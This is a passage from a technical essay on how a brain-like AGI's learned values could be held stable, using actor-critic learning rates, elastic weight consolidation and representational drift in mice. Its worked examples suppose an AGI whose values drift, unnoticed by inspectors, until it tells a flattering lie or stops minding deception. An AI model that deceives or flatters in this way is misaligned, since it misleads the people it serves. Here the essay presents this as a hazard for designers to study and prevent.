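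A designer could imitate this, but reliable reward is a poor test of whether a value is good. If people always thanked an AGI for flattery, it would learn to value flattery in a slow circuit just as surely as it would learn to value honest help, and the value placed on flattery would then be harder to remove.

The experiments are also weaker evidence about final preferences than the word "value" suggests. The monkeys wanted the pictures because they led to a drink, and their liking for the drink presumably stayed much the same throughout. In an agent with successor features, "this picture leads to a drink" would be a prediction, and only the worth of the drink would be a preference weight. The stable values in the tail of the caudate may therefore be as much knowledge as preference. To test this, researchers could teach monkeys a set of pictures over many days, make the drink unpleasant while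 the pictures were out of sight, and then record from the tail again. If its neurons still responded as if the pictures were good, they would be storing a value that no longer matched what the monkeys wanted.

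## Different learning rates for values, actions and the world model

The monkey striatum seems to learn some values quickly and others slowly. A programmer could do something similar in an artificial agent by giving its critic a much smaller learning rate than its actor and world model. Mathematicians have studied learners with two speeds since the 1990s. In the standard theory of actor-critic learning, however, the critic learns faster than the actor, which is the opposite of what a designer would choose if they wanted values to change slowly.

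### Why the critic usually learns faster

Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analysed pairs of updates that depend on each other and run at different speeds. Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, used this approach for an agent whose critic learns by temporal differences. Their proof requires the learning rates of the critic and the actor, α_c and α_a, to shrink over time so that:

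- Σα_c and Σα_a are infinite
- Σα_c² and Σα_a² are finite
- α_a / α_c approaches zero, fast enough that some power of this ratio has a finite sum

Each part can move any distance because the rates add up to infinity, and random errors average out because the squares of the rates have a finite sum. The condition on the ratio makes the actor learn ever more slowly compared with the critic. For example, the rates at update n could be 1/n^0.6 for the critic and 1/n^0.9 for the actor. The critic's rate would then be 8 times the actor's after 1,000 updates and 63 times after a million.

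The critic needs to learn faster than the actor because the correct value of a state changes when the agent's behaviour does. If the actor changes slowly enough, the critic's estimates can settle before the agent's behaviour has changed much, and the actor can use them to improve. In *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, Vidyasagar (2026) notes that the equations for actor-critic learning are unstable when both parts move at the same speed, but become stable when one is fast enough. Researchers still rely on Borkar's theorem, as in the convergence proof of *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026).

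In addition to the speed requirement, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that the critic's features must cover every direction in which the actor can change, or the critic's errors may push the actor the wrong way.

### When the critic lags behind

In the two-door example, the critic still gives the left door a value of about 6.6 because the agent used to wander, although the correct value is now 9. If the right door now leads to something worth 8, the critic wrongly rates it higher than the left. Correcting this would take nine visits to the left door at a learning rate of 0.1, but 89 at a rate of 0.01, and the actor would meanwhile be learning to go right. The mistake would last longer if the agent went left less often.

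*A Finite Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor Critic Methods* (2020) gives an upper bound on the critic's average error. Part of this bound comes from changes in the actor. If the critic's learning rate shrinks like 1/t^0.4 and the actor's like 1/t^0.6, where t is the number of updates, this part shrinks like 1/t^0.4. If the actor's rate shrinks only like 1/t^0.5, this part shrinks like 1/t^0.2. After 10,000 updates, it would be about 2.5% of its original size in the first case and 16% in the second.

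Out-of-date data can also make a critic lag. *BRACE* (2026) reports an experiment with mathematics problems in which some training data came from earlier versions of the model. As the gap between the current model and those earlier versions grew from 5 versions to 15, the average distance between the critic's estimates and their targets rose from 0.114 to 0.219. It stayed near that level up to a gap of 50 because the method limits how much old data can affect the targets.

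A designer may also have to slow the critic further if its updates use old copies of its weights. In one result in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026), the largest step the proof allows the critic depends on how old those copies can be. If they can be up to nine updates old, the limit is a tenth of what it would be with no delay.

In a brain-like AGI, the correct values would also change whenever the agent learned something important about the world. A critic that learns slowly would then lag behind both the actor and the world model.

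### A slow critic can still reach the same values

In *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?*, Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022) reversed the usual order, making the actor learn faster than the critic, and proved that learning still converges when the agent stores a separate value for each state. The fast actor finds the best actions according to the current values, and the slow critic then adjusts the values as if the agent always took those actions. In simulated problems with 400 to 10,000 states, the reversed method was about as accurate as the usual one and needed a similar amount of computation.

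*Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation* (2024) extends the reversed order, in which the critic learns more slowly than the actor, to critics that estimate values from features. *Single-Timescale Actor-Critic Provably Finds Globally Optimal Policy* (2020) describes conditions in which the actor and critic can learn at similar speeds. So slowing the critic doesn't necessarily ruin the agent's learning.

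The slow critic in the proof by Bhatnagar and colleagues converges to nearly the same values that an ideal agent would calculate from the reward function, so it doesn't keep its early values. If the reward function gives high reward to flattery, the slow critic will eventually assign it a high value too.

### Target networks

Many reinforcement learning programs already contain a slow copy of the critic. The critic learns from targets such as r + γV(s′). If it also supplies the V(s′), every update moves the target as well as the estimate. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) notes that training is then prone to diverge, which means that the estimates can run away instead of settling. Programmers therefore calculate the targets with a copy called a target network. *Discrete Flow Matching for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual update, which in words is:

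copy ← (1 − τ) × copy + τ × critic

The mixing rate τ is often 0.005, so each update keeps 99.5% of the old copy. If the critic's value for the left door fell from 9 to 0 and stayed there, the copy's value would fall to about 4.5 after 139 updates, since 0.995¹³⁹ is about 0.5, and to about 0.06 after 1,000.

A target network makes learning steadier, but it doesn't protect the agent's values. The actor normally learns from the critic itself, which updates at its full learning rate, and the target network, a copy of the critic, eventually takes on the critic's changes.

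### Slow change can still go all the way

A much lower learning rate has the same weakness. Suppose a value has a learning rate of 0.00001 and every experience pulls it towards the same new target. After n updates, it has covered this share of the distance:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

That is 63% after 100,000 updates and 95% after 300,000. An agent that made ten updates a second would reach 100,000 in less than three hours. A rate ten times smaller would only make the same change take ten times as long.

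A low learning rate does protect a value from influences that cancel out. Suppose the target varies randomly and independently around a fixed average, with a standard deviation of 1. The value ends up fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.23 at a learning rate of 0.1, and about 0.002 at a rate of 0.00001. This protection doesn't extend to a consistent flaw in the reward function, such as a reward for flattery, because its effects don't cancel out.

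A designer could limit the total change by shrinking the learning rates so fast that they have a finite sum. If the rate starts at 0.001 and falls by 1% after every update, the rates add up to 0.1, and the value can never move more than about 9.5% of the way to a fixed target. This breaks the condition that lets each part travel any distance, and it practically freezes the value within several hundred updates. Because this is a gradual version of stopping after a set time, it would also preserve any mistake the agent had made by then.

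### Synapses with several speeds

The neuroscientists Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a less abrupt way to stabilise what a learner has acquired. Their 2016 model of synapses, which Chua and colleagues adapted for artificial agents, works like a row of beakers joined by tubes. The level in the first beaker is the synapse's present strength, and experience changes it directly. The other beakers hold a longer record. At each step, the level u in a beaker in the middle of the row changes by:

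[a × (left − u) + b × (right − u)] / C

C is the size of the beaker, "left" and "right" are the levels in its two neighbours, and a and b are the widths of the tubes that lead to them. Suppose the first two beakers have sizes 1 and 2, the tube between them has a width of 1/8, and an experience raises the level in the first beaker from 0 to 1. At the next step, the level in the first falls to 0.875 and the level in the second rises to 0.0625.

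If the experience doesn't happen again, the first beaker keeps draining. If it happens often, the later beakers fill up too. A short run of contrary experiences can then lower the first beaker, but the others partly refill it. In a simple version of the model, each beaker is twice as large as the one before and each tube half as wide, so each beaker changes four times more slowly than the one before. The ninth beaker would change about 65,000 times more slowly than the first.

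This consolidates more flexibly than a single low learning rate, because the agent can adapt immediately and still recover its earlier state. But a long enough run of experience changes every beaker. The last one also leaks, so anything that experience stops supporting slowly fades towards zero.

### Fast and slow successor features

Chua and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents in a gradually changing world benefit more from stability or from extra plasticity. One test used a simulated building with four slippery rooms. The agent earned 1 point for reaching a green box and lost 1 for reaching a yellow one, and these rewards later swapped. It went through both versions twice, with 5 million frames for each. The floor replaced the agent's chosen action with another at a probability that rose and fell in a noisy wave, up to 45%.

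The other tests used four simulated bodies (a half-cheetah, a walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid) that earned reward for walking or running forward. Their mass changed every ten episodes, also following a noisy wave. Each agent had five runs with different random starting points.

To add plasticity, the researchers reset the last layer of some networks and the least useful units of others. To add stability, they either penalised changes to important parameters or used the beaker model. They applied the beaker model to ordinary value functions in some agents and to successor features in others.

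The stabilised agents generally did better than those with resets, and beakers worked better than penalties. Resetting the least useful units usually failed to improve on the basic agent, and with the humanoid, learning collapsed. Using beakers for the successor features worked best under the largest changes in mass, and enlarging the basic networks did not match it. Six or more beakers worked better than three, which suggests that the slow beakers were useful.

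The advantage depended on the kind of change. When the mass varied mildly, the simulated bodies did better with beakers on an ordinary value function. When it varied without a repeating pattern, beakers on successor features still helped the simpler bodies, but not the four-legged robot or the humanoid. With a third kind of random drift, the two uses of beakers performed about equally well. One likely reason is that a repeating wave brings back old conditions, which makes old predictions useful again. The researchers didn't measure plasticity directly, so the results show that resets were a poor remedy here, but not how much plasticity the agents had.

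This study stabilised the wrong part for a designer who wants to keep values fixed. The beakers held the successor features, which are predictions, while the preference weights had their own learning rate. An earlier conference poster, *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Timescale Successor Features* (Chua, Kaplanis and Precup, 2022), comes closer because it consolidated preferences as well as successor features at several speeds, and it reported that this reduced forgetting.

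In their 2026 study, Chua and colleagues found that a lower learning rate for the preference weights generally helped. They used 0.00000001 for the walker and the humanoid, compared with 0.0001 for the successor features. Their optimiser, Adam, usually moves a parameter by no more than about its learning rate at each update. Even 2 million updates would therefore have moved a weight by only about 0.02, so these weights were almost fixed.

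The agents' values could still change substantially, because the researchers trained the successor features ψ to make the product ψ · w match the reward. When what was worth pursuing changed, the features could change instead of the weights w. Suppose the weight on food stays at 10 and ψ at the left door is 0.9, which gives a value of 9. If the food starts to bring a reward of −10, the same training can move ψ to −0.9, and the value becomes −9. A negative amount of food makes no sense as a prediction, but the reward error is zero. To keep values in the weights, a designer would have to train the predictions on what actually happens to each feature, not on reward.

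### Critics that stop learning by accident

A critic can also lose plasticity when nobody wants it to. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in three simulated bodies with noisy observations or actions. They measured plasticity by asking how well the critic could learn small random changes to its own outputs:

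plasticity = (error before practice − error after) / error before practice

If practice cuts the error from 0.5 to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8. The researchers trained each agent for a million steps. In some agents, they reset the actor and the critics every 200,000 steps.

Resets improved learning on the two harder tasks. Across all three tasks, their advantage grew as the observations became noisier. When a four-legged robot had to learn to run, most agents that did no better than chance had suffered a severe loss of plasticity, and noise made this loss more common. On the easiest task, though, noise seemed to preserve plasticity, and resets didn't improve the final score.

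These results seem to conflict with those of Chua and colleagues, but the experiments differ. The noise stayed at the same level throughout training, whereas the masses and the slippery floor kept changing. Bordne and Biedenkapp reset whole networks several times, while Chua and colleagues reset only parts of them. So neither stability nor plasticity is a safe general choice.

A designer who wants a critic to keep good values can't rely on a loss of plasticity to hold them in place. In the hardest tests, plasticity fell most sharply at the start of training, when the agent knew very little. In the worst case, the running robot with very noisy observations, the basic critic's estimates grew out of control.

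Resetting the critic as a remedy would also cause a problem, because a reset erases whatever values the critic holds. The critic then learns values again from rewards and stored experience. If a designer had inserted a desire into the critic, as Byrnes once proposed, a routine reset would remove it. The designer would have to store the desire somewhere else or insert it again after each reset.

### When keeping the past is worthwhile

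Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, give a more general account of when old learning helps. They compare a learner that trains on all its past tasks with one that starts afresh on each new task. The first may have a head start, but if the old tasks conflict with the new one, it also keeps making some errors that the fresh learner eventually avoids. Suppose the head start saves 50 points of error in total, and the conflict adds 0.1 points per step. The added error cancels the head start after 500 steps, and from then on the fresh learner has the lower total error.

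This could help explain why some experiments favour stability and others plasticity. Old learning is useful if earlier conditions return, but gets in the way if they have changed for good. Lanzillota and colleagues also tested a compromise that trains only on a window of recent tasks, and it beat both extremes when the tasks drifted in a controlled way.

But values need a different test. These researchers judge learning by current performance, and they say their conclusions don't apply where memory matters for other reasons. An AGI might earn more reward by giving up its dislike of deception, so by this measure the dislike would be a burden, but a designer would want the AGI to keep it.

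### What a gap in learning rates can guarantee

If the learning rate is known and the target is fixed, a designer can guarantee how long a change will take. At a rate of 0.00001, a thousand updates can move a value no more than about 1% of the way to its target. Inspectors who checked every thousand updates would have many chances to notice a steady drift and stop it. At a rate of 0.1, the value would move almost all the way to its target between one inspection and the next.

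This guarantee applies to a single stored number. In a neural network, many values depend on the same weights, and a small change to those weights could affect some values much more than others. The Adam optimiser can also undo a planned difference in learning speed. It divides each step by the typical size of recent steps, so if a programmer makes one part's updates a thousand times smaller, Adam largely scales them up again. Chua and colleagues had to update their beakers without Adam for this reason. Inspectors would therefore have to measure how far the values had moved.

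A low learning rate is better suited to preference weights than to a whole value function, because the agent's predictions can then still update at full speed. This works only if the predictions don't start to encode the preferences.

The main reason to keep the learning rate of the value weights above zero is to let the agent correct mistakes, but a low rate slows corrections as much as it slows corruption. At a rate of 0.00001, 37% of an error would remain after 100,000 good experiences in a row. If the designer unlocked the weights only for supervised corrections, the protection would come from controlling when the weights can change, and the small learning rate would no longer matter.

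## Protecting the parameters that carry values

A designer could find the parameters in a value function that matter most to an agent's values and make only those hard to change, rather than slowing updates to all of them. Machine-learning researchers have developed such methods, though their aim was to stop neural networks from forgetting old skills.

A network that learns one task and then trains only on another usually loses the old skill abruptly, because both tasks use the same weights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) proposed a remedy called elastic weight consolidation (EWC), modelled on consolidation in the brain. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses grow and stay enlarged for months, and the mouse loses the skill if researchers erase the enlarged parts.

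### Springs of different stiffness

EWC has three steps:

1. Train the network on the old task until its parameters settle at values θ*.
2. Estimate how important each parameter is to the old task. Call this F_i for parameter i.
3. Train on the new task, with a penalty for moving important parameters.

Training normally lowers a measure of error called the loss. In step 3, it lowers this sum:

new loss + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

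Σ adds up the penalty over all parameters, and λ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each parameter toward its old value, with a stiffness of λF_i.

The usual measure of importance is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix:

F_i = average of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θ_i)²

Here p(y|x) is the probability the network gives answer y for input x, and the bracketed expression is how fast the logarithm of that probability changes as parameter i changes. The average covers the old task's inputs and, for each input, every possible answer, weighted by the network's own probabilities. "Diagonal" means the estimate treats each parameter separately.

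Suppose two parameters are both at 0 after the old task. The new loss for each is ½(θ − 1)², so the new task alone would move them both to 1. If λ is 10, each parameter stops where the pull of the new task equals the pull of its spring:

1 − θ = 10 × F × θ, so θ = 1 / (1 + 10F)

A parameter with importance F = 4 stops at 1/41, or about 0.024, while one with F = 0.01 moves to about 0.91. If both had the average importance of about 2, both would stop near 0.05, and the network would hardly learn the new task.

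Kirkpatrick and colleagues found much the same with images of handwritten digits, whose pixels they shuffled differently for each task. A uniform penalty reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the new task properly, whereas EWC let it learn the new task while retaining earlier ones. In a replication also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting on digit tasks, though it slightly impairs new learning.

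A low learning rate only delays a change, but the EWC penalty holds the parameter with F = 4 at 0.024 however long the training lasts. If the new loss were 100 times larger, the parameter would stop at 100/140, or about 0.71. EWC therefore makes values harder to change, but a large enough reward can still change them.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested EWC on networks that learned ten Atari games in turn. These networks estimated the future reward of each possible action, so the penalty protected a value function. Without EWC, the agents never learned to play more than one game, and their total score stayed below 1 on a scale where 10 means human level at every game. With EWC they learned several, though not as well as ten separate networks would have. The agents also had help, including a program that recognised which game they were playing and a few parameters reserved for each game.

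### Other measures of importance

*Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017) measures each parameter's importance during training instead of at the end. At each update, the method calculates how much of the fall in error came from each parameter. It adds up each parameter's contributions and divides the total by the square of the distance the parameter has moved (plus a small constant). If a parameter moved by 2 and accounted for 8 points of the fall, its importance is about 8/4 = 2. If another moved just as far but accounted for 0.4 points, its importance is about 0.1.

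In *Memory Aware Synapses*, Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017) point out that if a network has already had some training, this method will underrate parameters that barely move afterwards, even if the network relies on them heavily. A designer would therefore have to start recording before the agent acquired the values worth protecting.

Their own method measures how much the network's output would change if a parameter moved. This requires no correct answers, so measuring can continue while the network is in use. The network in a surveillance camera that always faces the same way, for example, could protect what it needs for that view and forget the rest. Protection based on what the network encounters would be risky for values, because if nobody ever tried to bribe an AGI, the parameters that would make it refuse a bribe might get very little protection.

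The measures are more alike than their definitions suggest. *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (2020) found that the importance scores from memory-aware synapses correlated at about 0.9 to 1 with the square root of the Fisher. In the two-parameter example, taking square roots changes the importances from 4 and 0.01 to 2 and 0.1. With the same λ, the important parameter would still be well protected, stopping at about 0.05, but the unimportant one would now move only halfway, to about 0.5.

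### How the Fisher estimate goes wrong

The original EWC paper didn't explain exactly how to compute the Fisher information, and programmers have since done it in several ways. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared five of them. In the harder of its two tests, a network learned ten kinds of image, two at a time. The table gives the network's final accuracy with the best λ for each method, averaged over 30 runs.

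| How the program computed the Fisher | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All old examples, every possible answer | 84.9% |
| 500 old examples, every possible answer | 84.6% |
| All old examples, one answer drawn from the network's probabilities | 83.8% |
| All old examples, correct answer only | 83.3% |
| Batches of 128 examples, correct answers only | 83.4% |
| No EWC | 69.5% |

The methods' best results are close together, but the best λ can differ by orders of magnitude from one method to another. The batched method, for instance, adds up the gradients of many examples and then squares the sum. If one example has a gradient of +3 and another has −3, squaring first gives an average of 9, while adding first gives 0, even though both examples depend on the parameter. A designer who copied λ from a program that uses a different method might therefore leave an agent's values almost unprotected.

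The Adam optimiser already keeps a running average of squared gradients, and using this average in place of the Fisher takes less computation. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) found in *Fishers for Free?* that it worked about as well as the Fisher in six settings. But the average includes gradients from earlier in training, so it partly reflects how important a parameter used to be.

A more serious problem is that an answer gets less protection as the network learns it better and becomes more confident. Suppose a network answers yes or no, the right answer is yes, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of yes. If p is the probability the network gives to yes, the full Fisher is p(1 − p), and the version that uses only correct answers is (1 − p)². Both are 0.25 when p is 0.5, but when p is 0.99 they are about 0.01 and 0.0001.

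Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, identify this as a major reason for EWC's poor results. They correct it by reversing the signs of the network's outputs while measuring importance, so that confident correct answers produce large gradients. In one test, a network learned to recognize 50 kinds of image, then 50 more in ten batches of five. Its final accuracy was 5.8% with ordinary EWC, 13.7% with memory-aware synapses and 58.9% with corrected EWC. Memory-aware synapses have the opposite fault, because they can also protect parameters that hardly affect the answer.

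*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) derives a more general correction, which divides out the size of each example's error signal. It improved accuracy by 2 percentage points on one image dataset but made little difference on a language benchmark. Wiest also found that examples with wrong labels can dominate the usual estimate, since the network fits them badly. If the usual estimate were used to protect values, it could give almost no protection to a value that the agent applied confidently in every example, and strong protection to the designers' mistakes.

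### Examples that bring out the values

To protect values with EWC, a designer would replace the old task with situations in which the agent's values affect what it does. Choosing these situations is difficult because if honesty and flattery lead to the same answer in every example, the penalty may protect a tendency to flatter. Wiest notes that the mathematics can't determine what is worth preserving, and that a bad choice protects the wrong behaviour even if the calculation is accurate.

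The penalty also has to fall on the right parameters. The agent at the two doors, with successor features, values the left door at 0.9 × 10 = 9, where 0.9 is its prediction of food and 10 is its preference weight for food. Raising the weight by 1 would raise the door's value by 0.9. Raising the prediction by 1 would raise it by 10. If importance is the square of these effects, it is 0.81 for the preference and 100 for the prediction. The penalty would then hold the agent's belief about where the food is over 100 times more stiffly than its liking for food. (The exact ratio depends on the units.)

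Suppose the agent also has a preference weight against stepping on the cat, but no cat appears in the designer's examples. The predicted amount of stepping on the cat is 0 in every example, so the importance of that weight is 0, and later training can change it freely.

The designer of this agent could apply the penalty only to the preference weights, whereas in an ordinary critic they would have to rely on the importance estimate to find the preferences.

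### Do networks settle by themselves?

A designer might not need a penalty if networks became harder to change as they learned, as the visual cortex does. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for this effect by blurring a network's training images, much as a cataract blurs a child's vision. After a number of epochs (passes through the training data), they switched to clear images and trained the network for 160 more. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times higher.

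The network had none of the brain's molecular brakes, so a critical period can evidently arise from learning itself. The total Fisher information rose quickly early in training and later fell, and sensitivity to blur rose and fell roughly with it. After that, the relative importance of the network's layers hardly changed, even when the images became clear.

But turning the images upside down or shuffling their labels for the same length of time did no lasting harm. Shuffled labels are probably the closest of these to a change in values, because the images stay the same and only the answers attached to them change. If values behaved like labels, they could still be changed after perception had settled.

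The early damage is also less permanent than it first seemed. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell by 3% per epoch, reaching about 0.016 after 60 epochs. Resetting it to 0.1 when the images became clear almost closed the gap with a network that had never seen blur. The falling learning rate can't fully explain the damage, since Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant rate. Still, anyone who can raise the learning rate of a network that has settled in this way can make it plastic again.

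Restarting the learning rate worked less well when the early damage affected only a few kinds of image. This damage was also harder to notice because the network still did well on other images. A flaw in a single value might be similarly hard to find and correct.

Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, offer a way to locate the end of a critical period. They track how far the network's weights have rotated from their random starting point and note when the rotation slows. Programmers can then stop using compute-intensive training aids, which reduced training time by up to 60%. The method doesn't measure whether the network has lost the ability to change.

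Language models seem to have no natural critical period for learning a second language. People generally find a new language harder to learn after childhood, but by then they seldom forget their first. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained small models on German or Finnish and then on English, or in the reverse order. The models learned a second language introduced late at least as well as one included from the start of training. They forgot almost all of their first language when training on it stopped, and training eight times longer on each language didn't prevent this.

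The researchers then added EWC after the first language, and both human effects appeared. The models kept much of their first language and learned the second less well. So a designer can impose something like a critical period, but it made the second language much worse. When the first language stayed at the level of a model trained only on that language, error on the second rose by about 1.5 nats, a unit of prediction error. This means that, on average, the model gave the correct piece of text roughly 4.5 times less probability. More training didn't remove this extra error, just as the parameter in the example never got past 0.024.

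### When values and knowledge share parameters

The two languages competed because they used many of the same parameters. If one parameter carries both a value and a fact, no choice of λ solves the problem, because a strong penalty on changing the parameter keeps the fact from updating and a weak one lets the value change.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured how much two tasks rely on the same weights by comparing the tasks' Fisher estimates. When the images were shuffled very differently for each task, the tasks relied on largely different weights in the layers near the input. They still shared weights in the layers near the output, because both tasks had the same set of possible outputs. A critic has only one kind of output, an estimate of future reward, so its last layers would presumably have to serve both old values and new knowledge.

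Attempts to protect critics have mostly failed. *Continual World* (2021), a set of robot tasks learned in sequence, reports that penalising changes to the critic harmed performance. *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested EWC and two other methods with penalty strengths from 10⁻¹⁰ to 100. The weakest penalties made no difference, and beyond a certain strength performance dropped. This may be because temporal-difference learning is very sensitive to the bias a penalty adds. The critic learns partly from its own estimates, so holding one estimate at an old value can distort others.

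Researchers often protect only an agent's actor from forgetting. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) explains that forgetting in the critic doesn't directly affect performance, because the agent uses its critic only in training. A brain-like AGI would use its critic to judge every plan, so protecting only the actor would not be enough.

These failures don't rule out protecting values. Each robot task had its own goal, so the critic had to learn new values to do well, whereas a safety designer wants the goals to stay the same while the agent learns new facts. Penalties also don't always fail on value functions. EWC helped the Atari agents, perhaps partly because each game had some parameters of its own. Even so, λ is hard to get right. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)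 found that EWC couldn't fully prevent forgetting in an agent trained with PPO, a popular actor-critic method, and that adjusting the penalty made little difference.

### Change that bypasses the protected parameters

An importance estimate describes the network at the moment of measurement, and a parameter that made no difference then can start to matter as others change. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their estimates, which were based on Fisher information, by adding random noise to the weights of an agent that had learned one game. Noise that mostly spared the important weights did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the estimates were a useful guide. But noise confined to changes that should have had no effect, according to the estimates, did as much harm as the noise that mostly spared the important weights. They concluded that they had been "over-confident about certain parameters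 being unimportant".

A designer could periodically remeasure importance, which requires keeping the old examples, but the reference point θ* must stay fixed. Some versions of EWC save memory by storing only the latest parameters as the reference. Suppose the parameter with F = 4 faces the same pull towards 1 in 100 successive training rounds, and the program resets its reference after each round. The parameter covers 1/41 of the remaining distance each time and, if its importance stays the same, ends up at about 0.92. With the original reference, it would still be at 0.024.

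Values can also change while every protected parameter stays fixed. Suppose a critic gives any plan that deceives someone a value of −5, and the designers lock that value. The critic also has an input that was inactive in all the designers' examples, so the weight on it has an importance of 0. Later this input starts responding to flattery, people reward the agent for flattering them, and the weight rises to 8. A flattering lie now scores −5 + 8 = 3, so the agent will tell it.

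Penalising changes in the critic's outputs on the old examples wouldn't help, because the new input is inactive in all of them. The designers could forbid new weights, but then the critic couldn't learn how valuable new means are, such as a smaller laser. In the flattery example, inspectors who checked only the locked number would find it still at −5. To notice the change, they would have to present the agent with a plan to tell a flattering lie and see how highly it rated the plan. Researchers have also tried freezing the parameters behind safe behaviour in language models, which a later section covers.

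## Representational drift and fixed valuations

A locked weight in a value function can fix a valuation only if its input stays the same. The input comes from the world model, which keeps learning. In some parts of the brain, the neurons that respond to a familiar thing change over weeks while the animal behaves as before, which neuroscientists call representational drift. If the same happened in a brain-like AGI, its designers could freeze every weight in the critic and still lose the values they meant to keep. (An AGI's concepts may also change in meaning, which is a separate problem. Here the concept stays the same and only its code changes.)

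### What a rotation does to a fixed readout

Suppose two units in an AGI's world model encode the idea of deceiving someone, with activities of 10 and 0. The critic multiplies each activity by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights are −0.8 and 0, deception has a value of −8.

After more learning, the same idea produces activities of 5 and 8.7. The pattern is as strong as before, but it has rotated by 60°. The frozen weights now give −0.8 × 5 = −4, so the AGI minds deception half as much. If the readout was aligned with the original pattern and the pattern rotates by an angle θ, then:

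new value = old value × cos θ

If the pattern that represents deception rotates by 30°, a fixed valuation keeps 87% of its strength, and at 90° it keeps none. Beyond 90° the sign changes, so the AGI would start to like deception. It is unlikely to like deception strongly if the drift is random and involves many units. Two random patterns across 10,000 units typically have a cosine of about ±0.01, so a drifting pattern tends to end up nearly at right angles to where it began, which would leave the AGI nearly indifferent to deception.

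The system would still know what deception was. The parts of its world model that use the concept would keep learning and could adjust to the new representation, but the frozen critic could not.

### Drift in the parietal and olfactory cortex

Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, followed neurons in the parietal cortex of five mice for up to a month. The mice ran through a virtual maze in which white or black walls at the start showed whether to turn left or right at the end. They had already mastered the task, which depends on the parietal cortex. When the researchers inhibited this region in other mice, the share of correct choices fell from about 85% to just above chance.

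On a given day, the activity of about 29% of active neurons indicated which kind of trial the mouse was on. Only about 2% of these neurons did so on every day that the researchers could identify them. After about 20 days, a neuron with a clear relationship to the mouse's behaviour was more likely to have lost or changed that relationship than to have kept it. Yet the whole population carried about the same amount of information each day.

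Drift went further in the piriform cortex, which processes smells. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020) recorded 379 neurons in six mice over 32 days. Fewer than 3% responded steadily to the test odours. They trained a linear classifier to identify four odours from activity in the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff. Its accuracy fell from 74% on the first day to 33% on the last, compared with 25% for guessing.

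The patterns rotated by 1.0° to 1.3° a day, and a curve fitted to the angles levelled off at 89.4°, nearly a right angle. If the patterns rotated at a steady 1° a day, a readout that was perfectly aligned at the start would lose half its signal in 60 days. The classifier failed sooner, presumably because it had to tell several odours apart from noisy responses while all their patterns were changing.

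In one experiment, Schoonover and colleagues gave five mice a learned valuation by pairing an odour with shocks. The mice tried to escape from that odour, but not from others, throughout the experiment, although its code in the piriform cortex drifted by about 1.2° a day, much like the codes for neutral odours. Either the circuits that receive the piriform cortex's output kept adjusting, or the mice recognised the odour using another region. The second explanation is possible because *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports fairly stable responses over months in the olfactory bulb, which sends input to the piriform cortex.

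Frequent exposure to an odour stabilised its code, but the odour's importance to the mouse did not. Codes for odours that mice smelled every day drifted by 0.4° a day, compared with 0.9° for unfamiliar odours. When the daily exposure stopped, the codes for the familiar odours drifted as fast as the others. If an AGI worked similarly, its code for something rare and serious, such as an invitation to help with a coup, might drift faster than its code for everyday favours.

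### Behaviour, recording errors and real drift

A neuron can seem to change if researchers confuse it with a neighbour or if the animal starts to move differently. Driscoll and colleagues checked each neuron's identity by eye and modelled its activity from the mouse's position, running and other behaviour. Differences in behaviour explained only a small part of the change. The mice also performed almost perfectly on the first few trials each day, so they weren't relearning the task.

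Schoonover and colleagues checked that they were tracking the same neurons by comparing the shapes of the neurons' electrical signals. A neuron's signals on the first and last days had a median correlation of 0.97, while signals from different neurons on the same day had a correlation of only 0.31. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar odours is even better evidence, because a failure to track neurons wouldn't explain why the same neurons' responses, recorded in the same sessions, drifted slowly for familiar odours and quickly for unfamiliar ones.

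Other laboratories have found steadier neurons. *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations* describes conflicting results from the motor cortex of monkeys, where measurement noise strongly affects estimates of what a neuron responds to. *Long-term neuron tracking reveals balance of stability and plasticity in functional properties* treats the question as unresolved, and mentions a recent study that attributed most of the apparent fluctuation to animals' unrestricted movements. Findings conflict even for the piriform cortex, where Wang, Boboila and colleagues (2020), in *Transient and Persistent Representations of Odor Value in Prefrontal Cortex*, found only minor changes after mice learned which odours brought rewards. Frequent exposure to the odours during training might account for the difference.

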